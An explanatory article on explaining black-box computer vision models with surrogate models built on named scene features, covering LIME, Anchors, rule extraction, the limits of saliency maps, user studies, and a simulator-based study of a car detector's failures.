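# Explaining Black-Box Vision Systems with Surrogate Models Built on Scene Features

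## What is a surrogate model, and what does it mean to build one on scene features?

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Engineers build surrogates for systems whose outputs they can collect but whose workings they cannot follow. They run the system on many inputs, fit a small model such as a decision tree to the outputs, and study the small model in place of the large one. A computer vision system takes images as input, and a decision tree over two million pixels would be no easier to read than the neural network it stands in for. A surrogate built on scene features instead takes as input things a person would mention when describing the picture, such as the weather or the distance to the nearest car.

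Suppose a car detector misses a car. A single image does not show whether the cause was the distance, the paint, the time of day or something else. The engineer wants to know in which kinds of scene the detector fails. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for SqueezeDet, a neural network that finds cars for self-driving vehicles. The street scenes come from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In one set, a car juts out over a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. For each image, the game supplied the time of day, the weather, and the other car's model, colour, heading and position.

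SqueezeDet got 34.7% of these scenes wrong, counting false boxes as well as missed cars. From these results, Kim and colleagues extracted a rule with three conditions: the other car is within 8.84 metres, it is a particular car model, and it is on one side of a certain line on the map. They generated 500 new images that satisfied the rule, and the detector failed on 87.2% of them. The detector does worse when the car is close, which few people would have guessed.

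### Terms and notation

The system to be explained is the black box, $f$. The explanation uses only the images $x$ given to $f$ and the outputs $f(x)$ it returns. A system can be treated as a black box even when its internals are available. Kim and colleagues examined SqueezeDet's internal activations in a separate analysis, but they did not use them for the failure rule above.

A scene feature is a property of a scene that a person can name, such as the distance to a car, the weather, or the presence of a bed. The literature often calls it a "semantic feature", "attribute" or "concept". The feature vector $z$ lists the values of these features for a given scene. The surrogate, $s$, is a simpler model that takes $z$ and predicts $f(x)$. It learns from the black box's outputs, not from the true answers. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule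 Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree trained on a neural network's labels. If the network mistakes a lorry for a car, a good surrogate predicts "car" too. The target can also be something computed from the output, such as whether the detector got the scene right in the traffic-island case.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs over a stated distribution of inputs. The distribution has to be stated because a surrogate that matches the detector at the traffic island may not match it at a T-junction. Researchers have not settled on one way to score explanations, including their fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups.

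A local surrogate is meant to match the black-box model near one input, and a global surrogate is meant to match it over a whole distribution of inputs. A local surrogate suits a question like "Why did the detector miss this car?", while the engineer's question about kinds of scene needs a global one, or at least rules that apply well beyond a single image.

### Two routes between images and features

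The black box takes $x$ and the surrogate takes $z$, so somebody has to link the two.

One approach starts from the features. A renderer $r$, which may be a simulator or a generative model, turns a feature vector into an image, $x = r(z)$. The engineer picks the feature values, renders the scene and runs the black box on the image, so the surrogate approximates $f(r(z))$. Kim and colleagues used this approach. They described each family of scenes in Scenic, a programming language for distributions over scenes, then sampled feature vectors from the description and used the game to render the images. The values of $z$ are known because they were used to make the image, and the engineer can generate as many images of close-up cars in fog as the budget allows. However, the images are synthetic, and the features are limited to those the simulator lets its user control.

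The other approach starts from existing images. An annotator $a$, either a person or another model, labels the features in each image, $z = a(x)$, and the aim is for $s(a(x))$ to be close to $f(x)$. This allows the black box to run on real photographs, but the annotator's mistakes carry over into the surrogate, and the features occur only in the combinations that the photographs contain. If every snowy picture in the collection was also taken at dusk, the surrogate cannot separate snow from dusk.

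Both routes discard information. Kim and colleagues reduced images of 1920 by 1200 pixels to a handful of values. Two images can have the same $z$ but different outputs from $f$, and no surrogate built on those features can reproduce the difference. The remainder is the part of the black box's behaviour that the chosen features don't account for.

### The recipe

Whatever the route, the work runs through the same steps.

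1. Choose the features. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, observe that this choice defines the question the explanation answers. If paint colour is not on the list, no surrogate can reveal that the detector misses white cars. The game gave Kim and colleagues map coordinates but no distance between the two cars, so they computed the distance and added it, and it became one of the three conditions in the failure rule.
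2. Obtain pairs of feature vectors and black-box outputs, by rendering or by annotating. Kim and colleagues generated 950 images per family of scenes for fitting and another 950 for testing.
3. Fit a readable model to the pairs.
4. Check, on pairs that played no part in the fitting, how often the surrogate agrees with the black box.
5. Read off the explanation: the weights, the branches or the rules. With a renderer one can go further and make new scenes that fit the explanation, then see whether the black box behaves as predicted.

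The fourth step, checking that the surrogate agrees with the black box, is easy to skip. Two papers on surrogates for image classifiers, *Explainers in the Wild* (Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) and *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022), divide the construction into data representation, sampling and explanation generation, with no separate stage for this check. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a simple rule describes the black box or only the surrogate.

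### The LIME objective

The best-known way of fitting a local surrogate is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), *Which LIME should I trust?*

For images, LIME does not use scene features. It cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of adjacent, similar-looking pixels that count as one unit each, and the feature vector records which patches are present (1) and which are greyed out (0). Greying out a random selection of patches gives a perturbation, an altered copy $\tilde{x}$ of the original image $x$, with its own list of ones and zeros $\tilde{z}$. LIME makes many such copies, runs the black box on each, and looks for the surrogate that minimises

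$$\sum_{\tilde{x}} \pi_x(\tilde{x})\,\bigl(f(\tilde{x}) - s(\tilde{z})\bigr)^2 \;+\; \Omega(s).$$

The squared bracket measures the misfit between the black box's output on the altered copy and the surrogate's prediction for it. The factor in front, $\pi_x(\tilde{x})$, weights each copy by how close it is to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to $\exp(-D(x,\tilde{x})^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. A copy with two patches missing therefore counts for much more than one with forty missing, and this weighting makes the surrogate local.

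The last term, $\Omega(s)$, penalizes complexity. Without it, the best fit might be a model with hundreds of weights, too many for anyone to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues imposed a hard limit by setting the penalty to zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ features and to infinity if it uses more. Finding the exact optimum is then intractable, so they first pick $K$ features with the lasso, a standard selection method, and then fit the weights by least squares. They set $K$ to 10 for a picture that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" with probability 0.24. The patches that supported "electric guitar" lay on the fretboard, which makes it understandable that the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

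LIME chooses its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same image can give different explanations. Knab and colleagues list this instability among LIME's recurring problems. Superpixels also have weaknesses. For example, a set of present and absent patches can't express that a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone.

The objective does not depend on patches, however. If $\tilde{z}$ contains scene features and a renderer produces the altered copies, the same formula fits a local surrogate on distance and weather. Setting the nearness weight to a constant and drawing scenes from the whole distribution of interest makes the surrogate global. Superpixels cannot support a global surrogate because, as Sokol and Flach point out, they are valid only for the image they came from. The seventeenth patch of one photograph is unrelated to the seventeenth patch of another, whereas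 "distance to the nearest car" means the same thing in every street scene.

### Linear models, decision trees and anchors

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The weights show which features raise the output, which lower it, and by how much. A weighted sum cannot represent an effect of closeness that applies only to one model of car, unless someone adds that combination as a separate feature.

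A decision tree handles combinations directly. Each internal node holds a test, such as "is the car within nine metres?", and the example follows the branch that matches the answer until it reaches a leaf with a prediction. The tests along one path, joined with "and", form a rule. A tree covers every possible $z$, which makes it suitable as a global surrogate, but Yuan and colleagues warn that it may have to grow deep to match a complex model, and a deep tree is hard to understand. Separate if-then rules are more flexible, though a long unordered list of them is also hard to understand.

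Anchors are if-then rules for a single prediction. In Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, the test of an explanation is whether people can predict the model's behaviour from it: coverage is how often they think they can, and precision is how often they are right. The full method came two years later, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. A rule $A$ is an anchor for the input $x$ if $x$ satisfies it and if

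$$P\bigl(f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \mid A \text{ holds for } \tilde{z}\bigr) \ge \tau.$$

The inequality means that among altered copies of $x$ that satisfy the rule, the black box nearly always gives the same answer as it gave for $x$, whatever happens to the other features. The left-hand side is the rule's precision, and the paper sets the threshold $\tau$ at 0.95. The rule's coverage is the share of all altered copies that satisfy it, and the best rule is the one with the highest coverage among those that pass the threshold. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the candidate with the highest estimated precision. For a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the words "not" and "bad" together anchored a positive prediction. A LIME explanation of the same sentence gives "not" a positive weight but doesn't show whether that weight applies to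 other sentences, and often it doesn't. An anchor provides no information about inputs that don't meet its conditions.

Anchor rules are clear, but the Alan Turing Institute lists heavy sampling among the method's drawbacks. It also lists the need to cut continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. The sampling was a practical obstacle for Kim and colleagues. Running the anchor search directly on the detector would have returned conditions on pixel values. Running it on the game and the detector together would have meant rendering a new scene for every query, which they judged very inefficient. So they fitted a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, to predict from scene features whether the detector would be correct, and ran the search on the forest. The resulting rules describe the forest, and they describe the detector only as far as the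 forest matches it. Running the 500 fresh images through the detector itself tested the failure rule directly, without relying on that match.

### From rule extraction to LIME

The idea is older than deep learning. Researchers in the late 1980s and 1990s called it rule extraction, and Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as producing a description of a trained network that people can understand and that closely approximates its predictions. One of the first methods, published by Saito and Nakano in 1988, searched through possible "and" rules and tested them against the network. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $3^n$ such rules, since each feature can appear as true, as false or not at all. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion rules. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*,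 verified candidate rules by passing ranges of activation through the network's layers, which requires access to its weights. In December 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* reviewed the many techniques developed by then.

Today's surrogates descend directly from TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN builds a decision tree using only the network's responses to queries. Because it can generate new queries, it has enough examples even deep in the tree, where ordinary tree-learning has few left. Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network, separately from its accuracy, or how often it is correct. On a heart-disease data set, the network classified 84.5% of test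 cases correctly and the extracted tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree learned directly from the data. The extracted tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases. On a set of DNA sequences, the extracted tree's accuracy (87.6%) was higher than its fidelity (85.7%).

These data sets had between 13 and 64 input features, each with a meaning that a specialist could state, so the tree could use the same inputs as the network. The individual pixels of an image have no such meanings. LIME (2016) and Anchors (2018) extended query-only surrogates to image classifiers by using superpixels in place of named features. In 2019, Kim and colleagues returned to named features, which they obtained from a simulator.

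### Readable systems and closed ones

A surrogate explains an existing system. The alternative is to build a system that people can read from the start, such as a short decision tree that makes the actual decisions. Such a system is its own explanation, whereas a surrogate is a separate model whose predictions can differ from those of the system it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues concede in the LIME paper that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for readable models rather than explanations of black boxes.

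That advice is hard to follow for vision. The *Anchors* paper notes that almost no readable rule-based system suits images, because the space of possible inputs is too large. A decision tree over scene features could make the decisions, but extracting those features from the pixels usually takes another neural network.

A company that sells access to a vision model through an online interface typically returns the model's outputs but does not release its weights. Its customers therefore cannot run Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image using the network's internal activations. They can still build a surrogate, since that requires only inputs and outputs, and LIME works with yes-or-no answers if the interface does not report probabilities. An outside auditor can do the same without the vendor's help. The queries cost money and take time, and explaining one Inception prediction took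 Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes in 2016. The vendor can also replace the model without notice, in which case the surrogate still describes the old one.

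## Why are explanations in terms of pixels hard to use?

Most explanations of vision systems are pictures. A heatmap, also known as a saliency map or attribution map, assigns a number to each pixel and shows these numbers as colours over the original image, with the warmest colours on the pixels that mattered most to the output. The simplest method computes $|\partial f(x)/\partial x_i|$ for each pixel $i$, where $f(x)$ is the network's score for a class. This measures how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many noisy copies of the image to remove speckle. Grad-CAM gives a smoother, blurrier map. All three methods need access to the network's internals. Occlusion needs only queries, because it covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

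A superpixel explanation, such as LIME's, is coarser than a heatmap because it marks whole patches, each with its weight in the surrogate. But both explanations have the same form, a set of places in one image with a number for each place.

### Where, but not what

A heatmap that highlights a fox's ears shows that the ears mattered, but not whether the network responded to their length, colour, pointed tips or fur texture. *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) gives an example simple enough to check, in which each image shows a single white figure that varies in shape, size, orientation and position. The classifier counts the white pixels in the top half of the image. An explanation based on named properties correctly attributed most of the classifier's output to the figure's vertical position and size, and almost none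 to its shape. A pixel map cannot separate size from shape, because the same pixels show both.

The same limit matters more when the picture shows a person. De Mijolla and colleagues also trained a network to predict which celebrity photographs people had labelled "attractive". An auditor would want to know whether age or gender influenced the prediction. Pixel maps did not show this, because the same region of a face carries information about both.

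When a heatmap highlights an object, viewers tend to conclude that the network uses the object, and perhaps that it uses it as they would. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias, because the network may rely on quite different features. A map that looks right is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

A heatmap can also be wrong about where the evidence is. A vision transformer divides the image into small squares and exchanges information between them, so after a few layers the data stored for one square also reflect the rest of the picture. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this effect in classifiers that report how much evidence each part of an object contributed. When they painted over a part with the image's mean colour and ran the classifiers again, existing models still assigned the part 75–95% of its original evidence,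 which must have come from elsewhere in the image. These classifiers build the explanation into the decision, whereas a heatmap for a black box is added afterwards, but any map that reads importance from the data a transformer stores for each square runs the same risk. Occlusion avoids it by changing the pixels themselves.

### One image at a time

An engineer whose vision system missed 300 cars can produce a heatmap for each one. Averaging the heatmaps achieves little, because a pixel that shows a bumper in one image may show the sky in another, and superpixels do not correspond across images either. Many of the properties the engineer cares about also have no location. Fog, dusk and the distance to a car affect large parts of the image at once, and highlighting a region cannot express that a car is nine metres away.

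Kim and colleagues point out that a person has to look at the highlighted pixels and judge which feature of the scene they represent. In their example, an engineer needs to know how the detector behaves across a population, such as that it generally misses cars of a certain model or colour, or cars on a certain stretch of road. With heatmaps, someone has to find that pattern by eye.

Judging saliency maps by eye is not very reliable. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of these maps, including interviews with professional developers. Some developers stopped looking for more bugs after a few examples suggested one, so they didn't know whether the problem affected the whole data set. People also tended to assume that highlighted features were relevant when an image was classified correctly and irrelevant when it was misclassified.

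Extracting rules over pixel values could automate the summary, but the rules would be hard to use. One might read, "if the pixel in row 412, column 873 has a red value above 96, and the pixel in row 415, column 20 has a blue value below 31, the detector fails." Even if this rule were accurate on a test set, nobody could picture the scenes it covers, collect more of them or warn a driver about them, and a small shift of the camera would make it refer to a different part of the street. Kim and colleagues turned to scene features because they expected pixel rules to be hard to interpret and use, though they did not test that expectation on users.

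### The choice of patches

Superpixels avoid the problem of millions of separate pixels, but somebody has to decide where to put the boundaries between patches. The usual algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, group neighbouring pixels of similar colour. These groups often follow the outlines of objects in a photograph, but on a scanned invoice they cut through lines of text and merge small print with the blank paper around it.

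Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much this matters. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 320,000 scanned documents from a public collection with 16 categories. They then used LIME to explain its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that it often confuses. They kept the classifier the same and changed the patches, trying the two superpixel algorithms, the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a plain four-by-four grid, and combinations of boxes and grids. For each choice of patches, they varied the number of masked copies from 100 to 8,000.

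Three of their measures appear below. Consistency is the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page, where 1 means every run puts the patches in the same order of importance. Local fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the linear surrogate reproduces. For the insertion score, Telnoff and colleagues started from a fully masked page and restored the patches from most to least important. A high score means the classifier's confidence recovered quickly.

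| Patches | Consistency | Local fidelity ($R^2$) | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes plus one background patch | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 |
| Text boxes plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

Text boxes beat both kinds of superpixel on all three measures. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to the match between the boxes and the structure of a document, but a four-by-four grid, which ignores the text entirely, was the most consistent choice of all. Part of the advantage must come from having fewer patches, since a surrogate with 16 weights needs fewer samples than one with hundreds. The finer grids, which add many patches, were less consistent than SLIC even though they kept the text boxes whole.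 The insertion score better supports the idea that meaningful patches help, because the text boxes clearly beat the grid on it. But that score is sensitive, since treating the rest of the page as one additional patch cut it from 0.764 to 0.179. Even the best surrogate in the table left more than 40% of the variation in the classifier's output unexplained.

The choice of patches also determined whether LIME revealed a flaw in the classifier. Many documents in this collection carry printed identification codes that happen to differ by category, and earlier research had shown that classifiers exploit them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC patches, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39, far below anything an analyst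 would look at. This comparison is one-sided because it includes only pages where text boxes succeeded and omits any where only SLIC did. Still, an analyst using the default superpixels would probably have missed the shortcut on most of those 15 pages.

### Images unlike any photograph

LIME learns about the black box from its outputs on copies of the image with some patches removed. The usual scheme removes each patch with probability one half, so a typical copy is missing half of the picture. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, but it has hardly any of these. With 50 patches, only about three copies in a million keep more than 40. Kleinlein and colleagues observe that the copies are far from anything one would consider a real image, and the black box was probably never trained on images like them.

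Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give two reasons why a network's output on partly masked images may mean little. First, nobody knows how to delete something from a picture. A grey patch is an object with edges and a colour, and in a street scene it might pass for tarmac. If the score falls when a patch covers a car, the cause may be the missing car or the patch itself. Second, a complicated network can behave unpredictably on inputs far from its training data, so its output on a half-masked street scene is little evidence of how it behaves on whole ones.

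A dishonest developer could exploit the difference between real images and the masked copies used to explain a model. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work that changed a model's behaviour only on the unrealistic inputs that explanation methods generate. The model still relied on an undesirable feature for real inputs, but the explanations did not reveal this. An outside auditor who relies on masked copies is therefore testing the system on the inputs where its developer can most easily disguise its behaviour.

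One remedy is to alter the patches more gently than masking does. Kleinlein and colleagues blurred the patches, added noise or changed their contrast, then compared the explanation of each clear picture with that of a distorted version. A good method should give similar explanations for both. With LIME's usual measure of nearness, matching the alteration to the type of distortion made the explanations more similar, or at least did no harm. That advantage did not hold up with a measure modelled on human vision, but switching to this measure brought the two explanations closer together in every comparison. The experiment used 25 reference pictures and measured only stability, so it does not show that the explanations were more faithful to the network. Another remedy is to replace masking with image editing, which can remove a car from a street and fill in plausible road behind it.

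### Randomising the network

A more basic worry is that a heatmap may have little to do with the network it is supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the layers nearest the output, and redrawing the heatmap. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a map of what it had learned should have changed, but some popular maps barely did. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, still traced the object's outlines much as an edge detector would, and people had taken those crisp outlines for insight into the network.

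Grad-CAM did pass the test, which is one reason Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) chose it for their user study in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. The test has since become routine, and Tomczyk and colleagues report that their part-based classifier passes it. Kumar and Ahuja applied the same idea to concept-based explanations. They randomised the importance assigned to each concept and found that the explanations still got a perfect score on one existing measure of faithfulness.

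Passing this test is a weak requirement, because a map of pure noise would also change with the weights and would explain nothing. The test can rule out a method, but it can't establish that people learn anything from the maps of methods that pass.

### Can people predict the model from its heatmaps?

If an explanation conveys how a model works, seeing it should help people predict what the model will do next. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 participants recruited online, of whom 723 passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images. While studying, some participants saw heatmaps from one of six methods, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching regions without reference to the model.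 Nobody saw a heatmap while predicting, so participants had to rely on what they had learned.

The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, participants without heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had studied Grad-CAM maps. Three of the six methods gave a statistically significant improvement, and the control maps did not help. The kind of explanation accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores ($\eta^2 = 0.089$), which Colin and colleagues call a medium effect.

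Heatmaps also helped on the second task, telling apart two families of leaves, but less ($\eta^2 = 0.042$). Participants without heatmaps scored 78.6% in the last round, compared with 82–86% for those using the three methods that gave a significant improvement over the whole task. Plain gradient maps were among the best methods for the leaves, though they had been among the worst for the huskies.

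The third task asked participants to predict the outputs of a standard ImageNet classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps for this task were less faithful to the model or more complicated to look at, and found that neither explained the failure. Across the tasks, the methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. For the husky classifier, learning that the heatmap highlights the snow nearly solves the problem. For the foxes, the heatmaps highlight similar-looking regions in both species, and participants still have to work out what about those regions matters. With three tasks the correlation is only suggestive, but it fits the argument that heatmaps show where a classifier's evidence is without showing what that evidence is.

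Nguyen and colleagues instead tested whether people can tell if the model's label is right. Their 320 lay participants saw an image, the label and the model's confidence, and most also saw a visual explanation. The images included ordinary photographs and ones altered to fool the model. On ImageNet, participants were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with three similar training images of the predicted class. On the harder task of judging dog breeds, accuracy fell from 61.7% without an explanation to 60.6% with Grad-CAM, 57.2% with similar training images and 56.7% with a second heatmap method.

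Heatmaps gave better results when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how common they are. Accuracy on ImageNet was then 84.8% with confidence scores alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. But a map that did not depend on the classifier performed about as well as the real heatmaps. It came from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture. Some of the benefit may therefore come from directing people's attention to the object, rather than from showing how the classifier works.

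Müller's review suggests that these mixed results are typical. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% reported some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% some null effect, and many reported more than one of these. None of the studies that asked people to predict the model's output found a consistent benefit. The best evidence of a benefit came from tasks in which people had to detect a bias or a bug, as in the husky experiment.

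More recent evidence comes mostly from medicine, where researchers usually test whether explanations help doctors make better diagnoses. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. In one of the few they rated as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues still count this study among the 23 out of 34 that found a positive effect on decisions, so that total partly reflects the benefit of the prediction itself. In another study with a low risk of bias, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real shifts and did not change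 their diagnoses.

Clinicians often say they like heatmaps, but not always. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, saliency maps received the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques offered. One surgeon said the map showed where the system was looking but not how confident it was. Another complained that it mostly highlighted the obvious anatomy and neglected the transitional areas, where a cut is most dangerous.

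### What pixels do better

Despite these weaknesses, pixel explanations have one large advantage over scene features because nobody has to choose the features in advance. A surrogate for the document classifier might use the number of tables, the presence of a logo and the amount of handwriting. Few people would think to add "has a printed identification code". The surrogate would then fit poorly or attribute the code's effect to the tables. Kumar and Ahuja warn more generally that any fixed vocabulary of concepts may miss important parts of what a model does. A pixel map covers the whole image, so an unexpected cue may appear in it, provided the patches are small enough to isolate the cue.

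The map also shows where the cue is, so the cue is easy to test. If the map highlights a code in the corner of the page, an analyst can cover the code and check whether the prediction changes. The developers in Müller's review used saliency maps in a similar way, to form hypotheses about what a network relied on and to spot attention to places that made no sense. In two of the experiments she covers, participants who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, although they did not reject it altogether.

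Pixel explanations also take little setup. They need only an image and a model, not a simulator, labelled attributes or an agreed definition of "close range". Once an engineer finds a suspicious cue in a map, they can name it and add it to the list of scene features. A surrogate can then estimate how often the cue matters across thousands of images, which the map could not do.

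## How is a surrogate built when a simulator supplies the scene features?

With a simulator, the engineer chooses what a scene contains before the image exists, so nobody has to label the image afterwards. Kim and colleagues developed this approach for the car detector SqueezeDet and tried it on four kinds of scene, including the traffic island. They use short programs to generate thousands of labelled images, fit readable rules to the labels, and then put the rules back into the programs to generate new images that test the rules.

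### From a program to labelled images

A Scenic program describes a scene with some of its values left open. The traffic-island program fixes the camera car at one point on the game's map and draws the time of day uniformly between 6:00 and 18:00. It places the other car at a random spot on the visible part of the island, facing within 90 degrees of the camera car's heading. The whole of the other car must be in view, in the right half of the picture, and between 5 and 20 metres away. Anything the program does not mention takes a random value from its full range, which covers 14 kinds of weather, 14 car models and any mixture of red, green and blue paint.

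The other three programs describe harder traffic. In the T-junction scenes, one car partly hides another. In the merging scenes, three cars join the camera car's lane at a place where the sun rises straight ahead. The cut-in scenes contain four cars. The nearest swerves into the lane while an oncoming one strays over the centre line.

Grand Theft Auto V renders each scene and reports the true box around every car. Kim and colleagues ran SqueezeDet on the image and scored its boxes with

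$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of cars the detector found, $FP$ the number of false boxes and $FN$ the number of cars it missed. A predicted box finds a car if it shares with the true box more than half of the area that the two cover together. An image with a score above 0.8 counts as correct, and any other image as incorrect.

This threshold is stricter for scenes with few cars. With one or two cars, a single mistake lowers the score to 0.8 or less. With four cars, the detector can miss one and still score 0.86. In the cut-in scenes, it could therefore miss the car swerving into the lane and still be labeled "correct", although Kim and colleagues chose these scenes because such a miss could be dangerous. This lenient scoring partly explains the low failure rate of 10.4% in those scenes.

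The labels reduce the problem to a search over scene features. Let $e$ be the comparison with the true boxes, which returns "correct" or "incorrect". The task is to find a region $Z'$ of the feature space where

$$P\bigl(e(f(r(z))) = \text{incorrect} \mid z \in Z'\bigr)$$

is as high as possible, and another region where the same probability for "correct" is high. A rule such as "the other car is within 8.84 metres" is a readable description of such a region.

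### A random forest in place of the game and the detector

Kim and colleagues extracted rules in two ways. They fit a decision tree directly to the 950 training pairs of features and labels for each kind of scene, and they also used the anchor search.

A decision tree needs only a fixed table of examples, but the anchor search needs new examples as it runs. Querying the detector alone would have produced rules about pixels, and querying the game and the detector together would have been too slow. At 20 seconds per image, a simulator would need more than two days to process 10,000 queries.

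The random forest avoids this work because it replaces the game, the detector and the scoring. Kim and colleagues ran the anchor search from up to 50 training scenes per label. They kept the resulting rule with the highest precision on the held-out scenes, breaking ties by coverage and then by brevity.

Kim and colleagues give no score for how well the forest agreed with the detector, in the main text or the appendix, so the quality of the match is unknown. The forest's errors can more easily hide a real rule than produce a false one that goes undetected, because only the rules returned by the search are tested on new images. If the forest predicts failures in foggy scenes that SqueezeDet in fact handles well, the search may return a rule about fog, but the detector will succeed when the game renders 500 new foggy scenes, showing that the rule is false. If the forest predicts success in foggy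 scenes where SqueezeDet fails, no rule about fog appears, nobody renders the scenes, and the weakness stays hidden. The test on new images also checks each rule only as a whole, so a rule with a superfluous condition could pass.

Engineers who test driving systems also use surrogates, but to find as many failures as possible. A fast surrogate lets them check far more candidate scenes than the simulator could run. According to *DreamTest* (2026), such methods use quick predictions for most candidates and run the simulator only on the most promising ones. Its example is SAMOTA, whose surrogates are standard curve-fitting models such as polynomials. These surrogates don't need to be readable, because the engineers are looking for failures rather than an explanation.

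*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) combined the two purposes. It used surrogates to label test inputs for slow systems, then learned readable rules from the labels. The rules were meant to identify failures caused by invalid or unrealistic inputs, and the resulting models were 83% accurate on average. The systems were computer-controlled machines and networks rather than vision systems, but the setup is similar to Kim and colleagues' forest.

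*SimFusion* (2026) describes a testing method that puts an interval around each of the surrogate's predictions, based on the surrogate's average error on validation scenarios. The method accepts a prediction if the whole interval lies on the "pass" side or the "fail" side, and runs the simulator if the interval crosses the boundary. This catches doubtful cases, but an average error can understate how wrong the surrogate is in rare kinds of scene, where an unknown failure is most likely.

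### What the rules found

Kim and colleagues also tried a version that uses SqueezeDet's internal activations. For each image, they recorded which units in one layer were on, then found the pattern most closely associated with correct detections. They split the images labeled "correct" into those with the pattern and those without it, did the same for the images labeled "incorrect", and extracted rules for these narrower groups. The rules still use only scene features, but finding them requires access to the network's activations.

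The table gives the best result of each kind. The "correct" columns show how often the detector was right, first over all scenes and then over scenes that satisfy a rule for success. The "incorrect" columns do the same for failures.

| Scenes | Correct: all scenes | Correct: best black-box rule | Correct: best rule using activations | Incorrect: all scenes | Incorrect: best black-box rule | Incorrect: best rule using activations |
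|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic island | 65.3% | 84.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% | 73.0% |
| T-junction | 72.3% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 41.8% | 44.9% |
| Merging cars | 61.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% | 49.4% |
| Cut-in | 89.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% | 17.6% |

In their introduction, Kim and colleagues highlight a rise in correct detections from 65.3% to 89.4% and a rise in failures from 34.7% to 87.2%. Only the rise in failures came from treating the detector as a black box. An auditor who could only query SqueezeDet would have reached 84.3% correct at the traffic island. In the other scenes, using the detector's activations improved the rules for success by about one percentage point.

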